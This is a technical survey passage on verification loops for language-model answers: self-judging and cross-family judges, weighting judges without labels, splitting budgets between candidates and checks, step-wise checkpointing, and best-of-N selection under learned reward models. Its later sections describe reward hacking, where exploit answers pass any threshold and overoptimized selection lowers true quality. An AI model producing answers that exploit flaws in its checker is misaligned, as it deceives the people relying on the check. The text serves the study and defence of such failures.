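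Lu and colleagues attribute this to similarity between the models, which they measured by converting the models' solutions to the same problems into vectors and comparing them. The judge accepted more wrong answers when the solutions were more alike. Among the 108 pairs from different families, gain also fell clearly as similarity increased. These results fit the idea that models that reason alike are likely to miss the same errors.

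Some of the difference between families may instead come from the strength of the solver. The formula for gain contains the factor 1 − p, so a strong solver leaves less room for improvement. A judge with τ = 0.9 and f = 0.2 has a gain of 32 percentage points when p = 0.5 but only 8 when p = 0.9. When a strong model judges itself, the solver is strong, while many of the models it judges from other families are weaker. Wrong answers from strong solvers may also be harder to spot, as they were for unit tests. The similarity results are better evidence for a shared bias, but they are correlations, and the similar pairs may differ from the rest in other ways.

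In two generations of Qwen models, reasoning training made the models better judges of other model families' answers but reduced the gain from judging their own. This is possibly because reasoning models already check their work while solving, which may leave few errors for another check by the same model to catch. Lu and colleagues found phrases such as "let me check" in 96% of the newer Qwen models' answers and 73% of DeepSeek's, compared with 1–2% for two older families. Counting phrases is a crude way to detect checking. The results also may not hold for much larger models, since all those in the study had at most 72 billion parameters.

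Gains also varied by task and were larger for maths, Sudoku and logic puzzles than for factual questions. A Sudoku solution is much easier to check than to find, whereas checking a factual answer usually takes the same knowledge as giving it.

### Combining judges without labelled answers

Judges from different families are likely to differ in quality, and an ordinary vote gives the worst as much influence as the best. Labelled answers would show how much to trust each judge, but they are expensive. In *FUSE*, Lee, Ma and colleagues (2026) instead estimate error rates from the pattern of agreement among the judges. If errors are independent and most judges are better than chance, two good judges agree more often than two poor ones, so comparing enough judges reveals the quality of each.

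Since real judges don't err independently, FUSE first adjusts each judge's acceptance threshold until the verdicts look as close to independent as possible. It then uses the estimated error rates to weight each judge. On GPQA Diamond, a harder subset of GPQA, an answer picked at random from 100 Llama 3.3 70B answers was right 42% of the time. Averaging the judges' scores to choose an answer raised this to 58%, and FUSE raised it to 64%, about the same as a method that had labels for 5% of the questions.

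The improvement was much smaller on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions. Lee and colleagues had seven judges score 50 answers per question from Gemini 3 Pro Preview. A random pick was right 52.1% of the time, compared with 51.4% for choosing by average score and 54.3% for FUSE. FUSE therefore got about 14 more of the 649 questions right than a random pick. On a set of olympiad problems where the judges were similar in quality and nearly independent, FUSE did exactly as well as averaging.

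Lee and colleagues did not test repeated calls to one judge, arguing that these only replace a variable verdict with the judge's average opinion of the answer. Averaging cannot correct an error the judge makes consistently, but it can help when the errors are mostly random. If a judge accepts each right answer on 90% of calls and each wrong one on 20%, enough calls will separate right answers from wrong ones almost perfectly. Lee and colleagues cite earlier results in which five calls to a strong judge typically did no better than one, which suggests that random error was not the main problem there.

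### Splitting a budget between candidates and checks

With a fixed budget, each check leaves less money for generating candidates. The table shows the chance of delivering a right answer in the original example when the checks are independent and an answer must pass every one.

| Budget in generations | One check | Two checks | Three checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 65% | 64% | 36% |
| 10 | 81% | 89% | 83% |
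| 20 | 82% | 95% | 96% |

A budget of 4 generations is enough for one candidate with three checks, or two candidates with one check each. At this budget, the second candidate helps more than the extra checks. With a budget of 20, a loop with one check has reached its maximum precision of 82%, and only better checking can raise it.

Iyengar's method, SPLIT, makes this choice using a small pilot sample of answers, usually 32 per task, and records which are right and which the judges accept. From these records it estimates how difficulty and the judges' error rates vary between tasks, and how strongly repeated verdicts on the same answer agree. It then predicts the share of tasks solved for every combination of generators, candidates and checks that fits the budget, and picks the combination with the highest predicted share.

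To evaluate the plans, Iyengar used half of the tasks for the pilot and the other half for testing. Regret is how many percentage points a plan falls short of the best plan in hindsight. The table gives the average regret for the eight judges, counting each judge call as one generation.

| Rule | MATH500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| SPLIT | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| SPLIT, assuming independent checks | 0.23 | 0.53 |
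| An existing rule that adds candidates faster than checks | 0.05 | 1.20 |
| Always one check | 0.10 | 2.58 |
| Always nine checks | 1.69 | 3.84 |

Always using nine checks is the worst rule even on GPQA, where nine checks per candidate solve more questions than one if the number of candidates is the same. Each check counts as one generation here, so a candidate uses 10 generations of the budget with nine checks and 2 with one. The same budget therefore covers a fifth as many candidates with nine checks.

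Choosing the best plan doesn't require an accurate forecast, because an error that affects all plans equally leaves their order unchanged. A version of SPLIT that used the judges' average error rates over all tasks predicted that nine votes would add 10 percentage points on GPQA with 64 candidates, but they added 4.8. The averages didn't reflect how the judges' error rates varied with the difficulty of the question. Yet the plans this version chose had a regret of only 0.11 points.

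SPLIT also did well in the other settings. Its best version had an average regret of at most 0.82 points, while every fixed rule lost at least 2.5 points in at least one setting. Always using the strongest model lost 12 points on maths problems with a simulated verifier, because small budgets were too small for even one answer from it. But on programming problems with real tests, that rule was only 0.3 points worse than SPLIT, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

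For software repairs from SWE-bench Verified, requiring a judge score of at least 0.5 reduced the share of bugs fixed from 32.5% to 25.1% when there was only one candidate per bug, because the judge rejected some correct repairs and there was no other candidate to use. SPLIT used no judge with one candidate, a lenient threshold with two, and a stricter one with four or more.

These results treat a wrong answer and no answer as equally bad. If a wrong answer does extra harm (L above zero), it is worth checking more than SPLIT recommends, and the judge that reduced the number of repaired bugs could still be worth using. The regret figures also leave out the cost of labelling the pilot answers. The pilot has to use the same generator and the same kind of task as the real work.

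SPLIT generates all its planned candidates even if the first one passes. In a simulation on programming problems, Iyengar found that stopping at the first acceptance solved about as many tasks for 5–25% less money. Spending the savings on unsolved tasks, and choosing the next task and model after each rejection, raised the share of tasks solved by 0.56 percentage points over the original plan.

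## A long task checked step by step

In many tasks, each step starts from the result of the previous one. Suppose a task has n steps, each step goes wrong with probability ε, and a mistake spoils everything after it. An attempt at the whole task then succeeds with probability (1 − ε)^n. At ε = 0.049, 95% of steps are right, but only 45% of 16-step attempts and 0.7% of 100-step attempts succeed.

A loop that checks only the final result has to repeat all n steps after a single mistake. If it also checks along the way, it can go back to the last result that passed, but it has to run more checks.

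### How often to check

Suppose that a check never errs and costs as much as generating v steps, and that the loop checks after every k steps. If the check fails, the loop returns to the last checkpoint and repeats those k steps. One attempt at a segment costs k + v and passes with probability (1 − ε)^k. By the formula c/s from the opening section, the segment costs (k + v)(1 − ε)^(−k) on average, and there are n/k segments:

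T(k) = (n/k)(k + v)(1 − ε)^(−k).

The table gives this cost, in generated steps, for n = 16 and ε = 0.049.

| Steps between checks | v = 1 | v = 4 | v = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33.6 | 84.1 | 286.0 |
| 2 | 26.5 | 53.1 | 159.2 |
| 4 | 24.5 | 39.1 | 97.8 |
| 8 | 26.9 | 35.9 | 71.7 |
| 16 | 38.0 | 44.7 | 71.5 |

The best of these intervals is 4 steps at v = 1 and 8 steps at v = 4. At v = 16, it is narrowly best to check only at the end, after 16 steps.

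When mistakes are rare, the cost per step is roughly 1 + v/k + εk. The term v/k is each step's share of the checking, and εk is the work repeated after mistakes. Doubling the interval halves the checking and doubles the repeated work, so their sum is smallest when they are equal, at k ≈ √(v/ε). Zhao and colleagues derive the exact minimum by setting the derivative of log T(k) to zero:

k* = ½(√(v² + 4v/β) − v), where β = −ln(1 − ε).

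This gives 4.0, 7.1 and 11.6 steps for the three values of v, while the approximation gives 4.5, 9.0 and 18.1. The approximation is accurate only when v·ε is small, and v·ε is 0.78 at v = 16.

Checking along the way matters more as tasks get longer. At v = 1, a 100-step task costs about 153 generated steps with a check every four steps, and about 15,000 with a single check at the end.

A similar well-known rule applies to computers that save their state in case of failure. *On the Combination of Silent Error Detection and Checkpointing* (2013) gives Young's formula for the best interval between saves, √(2Cμ), where C is the time a save takes and μ is the average time between errors. The factor of 2 comes from assuming that an error wastes half a segment on average. Here the loop checks for mistakes only at the end of a segment, so a mistake it finds wastes the whole segment.

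The square-root rule assumes that a check costs the same however many steps it covers. If checking k steps costs k times as much as checking one, longer intervals don't reduce the total cost of checking, so it is best to check every step. A language-model judge that has to read every step is close to this case. Zhao and colleagues show that if a check costs a fixed amount v plus η per step, the rule still holds with v/(1 + η) in place of v.

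### Forecasts and measurements with GPT-6 Astra

Zhao and colleagues tested the formula on chains of arithmetic. Each chain had 16 steps, and at each step GPT-6 Astra had to multiply the current number by one constant, add another and keep the last 16 digits. The researchers estimated the error rate on one set of chains, fixed their forecasts, and then measured the results on other chains. They expected 44.8% of chains to succeed without checks, and 51 of 100 did.

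The researchers then added checks at the three values of v in the table. A perfect program did the checking, and they assigned the cost of each check instead of measuring it. For checks every 1, 4 and 16 steps, the forecast numbers of attempts per segment were 1.05, 1.22 and 2.23, and the measured numbers were 1.05, 1.21 and 2.08. With v = 1 and a check every four steps, the forecast cost was 24.4 and the measured cost was 24.2. At all three values of v, the interval with the lowest measured cost was the one forecast. The match at v = 16 is weak evidence, because the forecast costs for intervals of 8 and 16 steps are within half a percent of each other.

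The next test compared policies on 100 new chains each: no checking, repeated sampling, checking each step with the model, going back to a checkpoint, and combining step checks with checkpoints. A rule fixed in advance chose checkpoints every four steps as the lowest-cost policy expected to fail on at most 10% of chains. This policy also turned out to have the lowest cost of those certified to meet the target. Its cost was 25.2, as forecast, and one chain failed. The simple formula with ε = 0.049 gives a cost of 23.8 and no failures, so the test departed slightly from the model behind the formula.

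The contest counted each segment check as 0.874 generations, the price of a verdict from GPT-6 Astra, but a program again did the checking. The program combined the constants of a whole segment into one multiplication and one addition, so it could have solved the task without the model. The experiment is therefore good evidence for the formula, but it doesn't show that a real judge could check four steps perfectly at that price.

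A capable model can also do many steps in a single call. Zhao and colleagues built chains of 16 maths problems, each needing the answer to the one before. A single call per chain got every answer right on 64 of 70 chains, while separate calls with a model checking each step did so on all 70. The single call used less than half as many input tokens, so it may be the better choice when an occasional failure is acceptable.

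### Steps that are not equally hard

In the arithmetic chains, error rates varied sharply between states, which violates the assumption that every step fails independently at the same rate. A loop that returns to a checkpoint before a hard step has to attempt that step again. For a given average error rate, uneven rates never lower the expected cost, and they raise it most when the intervals between checkpoints are long.

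Suppose that step 8 of 16 fails half the time and the other steps fail 1.9% of the time, which keeps the average at 4.9%. At v = 1, the expected cost rises from 24.5 to 26.8 with a check every four steps, and from 38.0 to 45.3 with one check at the end. Zhao and colleagues prove a general bound that doesn't require errors to be independent. If the chance of an error at each step stays between two limits, whatever happened at earlier steps, the expected cost lies between the formula's values at those limits. For limits of 2% and 10%, the range is 21.7 to 30.5 with a check every four steps, and 23.5 to 91.7 with one check at the end.

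If the hard steps are known in advance, checks can be placed just before and after them. In the example, checking just before step 8, just after it and at the end has an expected cost of 23.6, less than any regular schedule in the table. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) finds such schedules for a person supervising an AI agent. The method works backwards from the final check, using the costs already computed for later steps to find the best next checkpoint for each step.

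Results from coding agents also favour uneven checking. *SWE-VERIFIER* (Zou, Chennareddy and colleagues, 2026) trained a small model to score an agent's next action before the agent carries it out. If the score is low, the agent proposes alternatives and the small model picks one. The table shows results on SWE-bench Verified, with costs relative to the same agent without a verifier.

| Checking | MiniMax-M2.7: tasks solved | Cost | DeepSeek-V4-Flash: tasks solved | Cost |
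|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.5% | 1.00 | 72.6% | 1.00 |
| Agent compares alternatives at every step | 75.3% | 3.35 | 72.7% | 3.99 |
| Small model, alternatives at under 4% of steps | 77.2% | 1.09 | 74.3% | 1.13 |

The gains of about 1.7 percentage points are not much larger than the variation between runs, and the costs don't include the small model. The evidence against comparing alternatives at every step is stronger, since doing so more than tripled the cost and solved no more tasks. In an earlier trial with MiniMax-M2.7, Zou and colleagues compared alternatives only at the steps where the agent was finishing its work. This did slightly better than comparing at every step and cost little more than half as much. Checking at regular intervals didn't have the same benefit.

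### When the step checks make mistakes

A step check that sometimes accepts wrong results lets a few mistakes through at every step, and these add up. If a share q of accepted steps is wrong, the chain fails with probability

1 − (1 − q)^n,

which is about nq when that product is small. To keep the failure rate of the chain fixed, q therefore has to shrink in proportion to 1/n.

Requiring each step to pass several independent checks lowers q but also rejects more correct steps ("Answers checked several times by language-model judges"). The table shows what is needed to keep the whole chain's failure rate below 10% at ε = 0.049, for a good check (τ = 0.9, f = 0.1) and a poor one (τ = 0.7, f = 0.3).

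| Steps in the task | Largest allowed q | Good check: checks needed | Attempts per step | Poor check: checks needed | Attempts per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.66% | 1 | 1.2 | 3 | 3.1 |
| 100 | 0.11% | 2 | 1.3 | 5 | 6.3 |
| 1,000 | 0.011% | 3 | 1.4 | 8 | 18 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00001% | 6 | 2.0 | 16 | 316 |

The number of checks grows only with the logarithm of n, but the number of attempts grows faster. Zhao and colleagues prove that the attempts per step grow in proportion to (n/δ)^α, where δ is the allowed failure rate of the chain and

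α = ln(1/τ)/ln(τ/f).

This exponent is 0.05 for the good check and 0.42 for the poor one. It is zero if the check never rejects a right step.

Adding more checks cannot make a long task reliable if the checks share a blind spot. If 5% of wrong steps pass every check, at least 0.26% of accepted steps are wrong no matter how many checks there are, so a 100-step task fails at least 23% of the time. In the GPT-6 Astra experiments, the model's verdicts also depended on the kind of error, and they differed between natural mistakes and ones the researchers had planted. A false-acceptance rate measured on planted errors may therefore be misleading.

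*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) measured how well models check the steps of difficult proofs. Mathematicians graded 1,860 steps in 200 solutions, mostly to olympiad problems, written by three leading models of the time. For the best verifier, GPT-5, accuracy on right steps and accuracy on wrong steps had a mean of 86.5% and a harmonic mean of 85.8%, so the two accuracies must be about 94% and 79%. The lower figure is probably for wrong steps, because weaker verifiers in the study accepted nearly every step. With τ = 0.94, f = 0.21 and ε = 0.049, one check per step would lower the failure rate from 55% to 17% over 16 steps, but a 100-step task would still fail 68% of the time.

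Occasional checkpoints can catch mistakes that the step checks miss. Zhao and colleagues give an example with ε = 0.05, where an imperfect step check (τ = 0.95, f = 0.01) takes as much work as 0.2 generations and a perfect check of a whole segment takes as much as 2. Over 1,020 steps, using only the perfect check takes the work of 1.81 generations per step at the best interval. Running the imperfect check twice on every step takes 1.63 and leaves up to a 5% chance of failure. Running it once on every step removes most mistakes early, so the perfect check needs to run only every 51 steps. This combination takes 1.41 and leaves no errors.

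If there is no verifier, the loop can generate each step several times and keep the most common result. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) did this for the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks, which takes over a million moves. Nearly all the cost came from the first three rounds of votes, because few moves needed more. Zhao and colleagues prove that the number of votes needed per step grows with the logarithm of n, and that on some tasks no method can avoid this growth without getting feedback or revising earlier steps. Voting also works only if the right result is the most common one at every step.

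### Going back when a step verifier is unreliable

A step verifier often has to judge an unfinished answer whose mistakes may not show until later. Botta, Li and colleagues (2025) study an ideal verifier in *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation*. It accepts the beginning of an answer exactly when some continuation would be right. They count calls to the generator, each of which produces one symbol.

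In the paper's simplest example, the generator picks each of n symbols by tossing a coin, and only the string of n zeros is correct. Checking only finished strings takes n·2^n generator calls on average, while checking every symbol takes 2n. For n = 16, that is about a million calls compared with 32. The two formulas are T(n) and T(1) for ε = 0.5 and free checks.

Botta and colleagues also prove that some tasks are hard for every method that lacks a step verifier. Suppose an answer must contain an even number of ones. The generator picks the first n − 1 symbols by coin toss, then picks a last symbol that makes the number of ones odd, unless the first n − 1 symbols match one secret sequence, in which case it makes the number even. The only way to find that sequence is to try it. They put the expected number of calls at 2^(n−1) or more. Trying the sequences in random order would take about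 half that, but the number still doubles with every extra symbol.

The ideal verifier can be very hard to build. Botta and colleagues show that even when a finished answer is easy to check, finding a right one can be NP-hard, which means no known method solves every case quickly. Their example is choosing numbers from a list that add up to a given total. An ideal step verifier would make that choice easy, so computing its verdicts must be just as hard.

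In practice, people train step verifiers, and these make mistakes. Botta and colleagues trained a simple one for strings of balanced brackets and let the loop erase several symbols after a rejection. They tested it on beginnings where the generator tended to make mistakes. Without a verifier, the generator completed 33% of these strings correctly. Allowing one erasure of two symbols raised this to 42%, and allowing four erasures of six symbols each raised it to 92%. Longer erasures helped because the problem often started before the symbol that broke the rules.

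The gain was smaller on a realistic task, writing test cases for a Python function, where the share of distinct correct test cases rose from 66% to 71%. The loop could erase only four times, so each false rejection wasted one of those erasures. Erasing only when the verifier assigned a high probability to a mistake worked better than erasing whenever that probability was above 50%.

Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*, prove how much going back can achieve. Their verifier estimates the chance that an unfinished answer will turn out right. The usual method chooses each next symbol with probability proportional to the generator's probability times this estimate. Suppose every string of *a*'s and *b*'s is right and the verifier overrates those ending in *a* by 10%. The method then picks *a* 52.4% of the time instead of 50%. This small bias accumulates,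 so a string of 400 letters has about 210 *a*'s on average instead of 200, a shift of about one standard deviation. Because every string is right, the bias matters only to someone who needs a representative sample of right answers.

Their method, VGB, can also delete the last symbol, with probability proportional to the estimate for the current string. If the verifier overrates a partial answer, VGB enters it too often but also leaves it too often. These errors cancel, so the finished answers have the right distribution.

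The proof requires an exact check of finished answers and estimates that are always within a fixed factor of the truth. The running time then grows roughly as n³, where n is the length of the answer, and Rohatgi and colleagues say a small change would reduce this to n². Doubling the length multiplies the time by about eight, or four with the change, but it squares the expected number of attempts for a loop that checks only the end. The assumption about estimates fails if the verifier gives an estimate of zero to a beginning that could still lead to a correct answer, or a positive estimate to one that can't.

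They also prove a weaker result for estimates that are accurate only on average, without an exact final check. The method can still reach most right answers, but it may produce them much less often than it should, and the time bound grows as n⁵. The estimates must be accurate on average over the beginnings of right answers. Accuracy on the generator's ordinary output is not enough for any efficient method, because right answers may be rare in that output.

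The experiments used small models and short tasks. On Python test cases, VGB matched the target distribution of lengths better than the usual method, but produced about the same share of distinct test cases. Most of its benefits took extra computation. However, it found correct answers faster on a synthetic task where the verifier's estimates reflected mistakes only after a delay.

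## Answers selected by a learned reward model

Developers usually train a reward model on pairs of answers in which a person or another model has marked the better one. The reward model can score answers to tasks that have no proof checker or test suite, such as summarising an article. But its training data is limited, so it scores some answers too high. A loop that keeps only high-scoring answers also keeps these overrated ones. More attempts can therefore make the delivered answers worse, even if the generator stays the same ("A model trained on what its checker accepts" covers generators that change).

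### Why a high score is partly error

Suppose that an answer's score is its true quality plus an independent error, and that both are normally distributed with mean 0. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the average quality of the answers with score x:

average quality = x · Var(quality)/(Var(quality) + Var(error)).

If quality and error have equal variance, answers that score 4 have an average quality of 2, and the other 2 points are error. Exceptional answers are rare, so a score of 4 more often comes from a good answer that was scored too high than from an exceptional answer that was scored correctly.

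In this model, higher scores overstate quality by more, but quality still rises with the score, so stricter selection always helps. Quality declines only if the reward model makes a different kind of error. For instance, longer answers might always be better in the training data, so the reward model gives its highest scores to extremely long answers, even though extra text adds nothing beyond some length. Strict selection favours answers unlike those the reward model learned from, and its scores are least reliable for such answers. Gao and colleagues think this is the main reason for the declines they observed.

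### What selection pressure costs

Selection pressure is how far the delivered answers depart from the generator's ordinary output. The usual measure is the KL divergence, which is the average of log(p/q) over the delivered answers, where p is an answer's probability under selection and q is its probability in a single attempt. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

For a retry loop this average is easy to find if the verifier is deterministic, meaning that it always gives the same answer the same verdict. The loop multiplies the probability of every answer it accepts by 1/s, so the logarithm is the same for all of them:

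KL = log(1/s) = log E[T].

If the verifier always gives the same verdict on the same answer, the expected number of attempts is e^KL, so each extra nat of KL divergence multiplies it by about 2.7. Reaching 5 nats takes about 148 attempts on average, and reaching 10 nats takes about 22,000. If the verifier is partly random, the KL divergence is lower than log(1/s), where s is the probability that an attempt is accepted. For example, accepting answers by coin toss doubles the expected number of attempts but leaves the KL divergence at zero.

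For best-of-N, describe each candidate by its quantile u, the share of ordinary answers that score lower. In a single attempt all quantiles are equally likely, while the winner's quantile has density N·u^(N − 1). The KL divergence is the average of log(N·u^(N − 1)) over winners. Since log u averages −1/N for the highest of N candidates,

KL = log N − (N − 1)/N.

This expression is exact if candidates never tie. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) gives it as an upper bound, and *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proposes an estimate of the actual value based on the probabilities of the delivered answers.

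For large N the formula is close to log N − 1, so best-of-N applies about one nat less selection pressure than a threshold loop with the same average number of attempts. A loop that averages 14 attempts applies 2.65 nats, and best-of-N needs 38 candidates to match it. The loop's stronger selection helps when the verifier is good but can hurt when it is flawed.

### Exploits that pass any threshold

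The example in "Maths answers scored against an adjustable threshold" had p = 0.1, with scores drawn from N(0, 1) for wrong answers and N(2, 1) for right answers. Suppose now that 2% of the wrong answers are exploits, which pass at any threshold because of a flaw in the reward model.

| Threshold | Expected attempts | KL in nats | Exploits among accepted answers | Precision | Precision without exploits |
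|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.1 | 1.4 | 7% | 0.35 | 0.37 |
| 2 | 11 | 2.4 | 20% | 0.57 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 29 | 3.4 | 51% | 0.45 | 0.93 |
| 4 | 49 | 3.9 | 89% | 0.11 | 0.99 |

Raising the threshold removes other answers but leaves the exploits, so exploits make up a growing share of the accepted answers. Precision peaks at 58% with a threshold of about 2.25. At a threshold of 4, an accepted answer is hardly more likely to be right than an unchecked one.

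The exploits also make the loop look efficient. At a threshold of 4, they cut the average number of attempts from 434 to 49. No threshold takes more than 56 attempts on average, because 1.8% of all candidates are exploits and the loop stops whenever it generates one.

A standard test of the reward model, which measures how often a random right answer outscores a random wrong one, would barely detect the exploits, since they lower the rate only from 92% to 90%. Checking answers accepted at a high threshold is much more informative, because about 90% of those accepted at a threshold of 4 are exploits.

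Best-of-N has the same weakness, because it selects an exploit whenever the candidates include one. The chance that they include none is 0.982^N, which falls to one half at N = 38. Accuracy is about 45% with 14 or 25 candidates and about 30% with 59. It declines more slowly than with the threshold loop. At a threshold of 4, the loop makes 49 attempts on average and is right 11% of the time, while best-of-49 is right about a third of the time.

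### The first measurements of the decline

Measuring the effect on real tasks takes a very large number of human judgments. Gao and colleagues avoided this by treating the scores of a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold model, as the truth. They used the gold model to compare pairs of answers, then trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on its preferences. Finally, they selected answers with a proxy and scored them with the gold model.

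As N grew, the average gold score first rose and then fell. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, and the average score of a single attempt set to zero, the curve for best-of-N was close to

gold score = d(α − βd).

The coefficients α and β depend on the proxy. Gao and colleagues chose this form from data with N up to 1,000 (6 nats), and it then correctly predicted the results up to N = 60,000 (10 nats).

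The score peaks where its derivative, α − 2βd, is zero. This happens at d = α/(2β), where the score is α²/(4β). A caption in the paper gives α/(2β) as the maximum score, but that is the distance at which the maximum occurs. The KL divergence at the peak is d², and the formula for best-of-N then gives the best N as approximately e^(KL + 1).

With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gain peaks at d = 2, where the KL divergence is 4 nats and N is about 147. If β were 10% higher, the best N would be only 73, so a small error in the fit changes the best N a lot. It has little effect on the gain, because the curve is flat near its peak. Using 147 candidates when 73 is best would lose only 1% of the gain.

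The smooth curve appears only as an average over many questions. When the question was what is full of holes but still holds water, the answer with the highest proxy score among 10 candidates was "A sponge", while among 100 it was a muddled description of a tornado. The proxy score rose from 0.23 to 0.90, and the gold score fell from 0.48 to −0.34. Among 30,000 candidates, the selected answer was a description of a pothole, with a gold score of 0.55, higher than the sponge's. The gold model is also a learned judge that makes errors, so the study shows how far the proxy drifts from the gold model but not how well either matches what people want.

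Larger proxies had smaller values of β, so more selection was possible before the gold score fell. The study compared only two generators, with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters. The larger one gained less from selection, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, so the best N was almost the same for both. The formula applies only to best-of-N. Reinforcement learning followed a different curve and used far more KL divergence for the same change in score, so Gao and colleagues advise against using KL to compare methods.

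### How much selection the training data can support

Gao and colleagues found that more training data gave better gold scores, but they found no clean law for it. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one:

best gain in quality ∝ √min(log M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model and K is the limit on KL divergence. With plenty of data, K sets the gain. Once K exceeds about log M, further selection brings nothing unless the reward model gets more data.

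The square root of K comes from the shape of the normal distribution. The best of 100 draws is on average 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 10,000 is only 3.9 above. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) uses the general bound that no selection rule can gain more than √(2·log N) standard deviations from N candidates. So even with a perfect verifier, each further improvement takes many more attempts than the one before.

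The dependence on M has a similar origin. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, and in the model that Aouad and colleagues analyse, they reveal nothing about any other answer. If σ is the standard deviation of quality and a is the share of all possible answers that suit a given prompt, the gain is at most

σ√(2·min(K, log(1 + 2aM))).

Comparing every pair within a small set of answers comes close to this bound, but with √M in place of M. The two results imply that the best N grows at least as fast as √M and at most as fast as M. They don't determine its value, which depends on constants such as a.

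The experiment used a reward model with 70 billion parameters as the gold model and main proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. M ranged from 600 to 300,000. The researchers generated 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts. For each proxy, they found the N with the highest average gold score and recorded the gain at that N. With the smallest proxy, a straight line in √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in the gain, compared with 80.3% for a line in √M and 57.1% for a line in M.

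This is strong evidence that the benefit of more data diminishes quickly. If the gain is exactly proportional to √log M, raising M from 600 to 300,000 increases it by only 40%, and doubling M again adds less than 3%. The evidence for the square root is weaker, because a line in log M explained 99.0% of the variation. With noisy preference labels, log M fitted the smallest proxy slightly better, while √log M had a small but statistically significant advantage for the larger proxies without noise. Each fit uses only ten values of M. The experiments increased M by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, so the law may partly reflect the variety of prompts rather than the number of comparisons.

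Under both the new law and the earlier one, the gain at first grows like √K, and a reward model supports only a limited amount of selection. Beyond that limit, the earlier curve falls while the new one levels off, because the new law describes the best gain available when N is chosen to suit the proxy. The proofs also assume an ideal reward model that scores each answer by its expected quality given the data, so selecting on its scores cannot lower expected quality. Real reward models don't have this property, so the law describes how much can be gained but not what happens if N keeps increasing.

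### When quality falls and when it levels off

Whether stricter selection eventually stops working depends on how common very large errors are. In the example without exploits, right answers score 2 points higher on average than wrong ones, so a right answer needs an error of x − 2 to reach a very high score x, while a wrong answer needs an error of x. A score of x is good evidence that an answer is right if errors of x − 2 are much more common than errors of x.

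- **Normal errors.** The smaller error is e^(2x − 2) times as common, a ratio that grows without limit, so precision approaches 100%.
- **Laplace errors.** This distribution is more sharply peaked and its tails fall exponentially. With a standard deviation of 1, the smaller error is about 17 times as common however high the score, so precision levels off.
- **Heavy-tailed errors.** In Student's t distribution, for example, very large errors become rarer only slowly. The ratio approaches 1, so an extreme score says almost nothing about quality and precision returns to p.

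The table gives the precision for each type, always with a standard deviation of 1 and p = 0.1. The last column uses a t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom.

| Threshold | Normal errors | Laplace errors | Heavy-tailed errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.53 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.73 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| 4 | 0.99 | 0.65 | 0.42 |

At a threshold of 1 or 2, the verifier with heavy-tailed errors is the best of the three. But at a threshold of 10, it needs about 4,400 attempts on average and is right only 18% of the time.

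*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) proves these three outcomes for any quality scale with a maximum. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) considers quality with no upper limit and a loop whose threshold keeps rising. If the error has a heavy tail and quality has a sufficiently lighter one, the average quality of accepted answers returns to that of ordinary output. If the error's tail falls faster than any exponential, the average quality of accepted answers rises without limit.

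These results all assume that the error is independent of quality, which Kwa and colleagues say seems to be false in practice. Gui and colleagues show that if low-quality answers have the most variable errors, selected answers can be worse than a single random one, even when the errors are normally distributed. The scores in "When wrong answers get the highest scores" behaved this way. Exploits also violate the assumption, because only wrong answers can be exploits.

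A more general result of theirs needs no assumption about errors. Let Q(u) be the average quality of answers at quantile u of the score. The expected quality under best-of-N is then

V(N) = ∫₀¹ Q(u) · N·u^(N − 1) du.

A new candidate changes the result only if it scores higher than the current winner, so its effect depends mostly on how Q changes near the quantile 1 − 1/N. For example, a flaw in the top 1% of scores has little effect with 10 candidates but a large effect with several hundred. Gui and colleagues prove that V has no more turning points than Q. If Q never falls, neither does V, and if Q rises and then falls, V has at most one peak.

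### How often selection backfires

Kwa and colleagues examined the score distributions of two open reward models. They tested one on random strings of tokens, and the other on both random strings and 16,000 texts written by a language model. The scores were mostly close to normal, though one of the tests on random strings was ambiguous. The researchers take light-tailed scores as a sign that the errors are light-tailed too, but samples of this size could still miss an exploit that occurs once in 100,000 answers.

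Gui and colleagues tested 13 reward models on five tasks, using 32 answers per prompt whose correctness was known. In 6 of the 65 combinations of model and task, all on the MBPP+ programming exercises, the highest-scoring eighth of answers was less accurate than the answers as a whole. With the reward model Eurus-RM-7B, accuracy peaked at 2 candidates and was 5.9 percentage points lower at 32. With three other reward models, including one with 340 billion parameters, selecting from any number of candidates was less accurate than taking a single answer, and selecting from 32 was 8 to 17 points less accurate.

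They also tested capping N at the point where accuracy starts to fall, which they found using labelled answers. Compared with always using 32 candidates, the cap improved accuracy on separate prompts by 9.2 points on the six bad combinations and by 0.85 points on average across all 65. Plain ranking accuracy, the share of pairs in which the right answer outscores the wrong one, predicted where a cap would help almost as well as the accuracy of the top scores did. These reward models were probably poor judges of code in general, unlike the model in the exploit example, whose ranking accuracy was 90%.

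Declines in accuracy seem more common when studies test larger budgets and report results for each problem separately. Yano and colleagues scored 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 pairs of a problem and a generator. In 71% of the pairs, right answers had a higher mean score but wrong answers had a larger spread of scores, which in their theory eventually leads to a decline. With one 8-billion-parameter reward model, average accuracy over all pairs rose from 33.5% with 32 candidates to 39.5% with 8,192, but accuracy on the pairs they classed as reward hacking fell from 15.7% to 4.9%.

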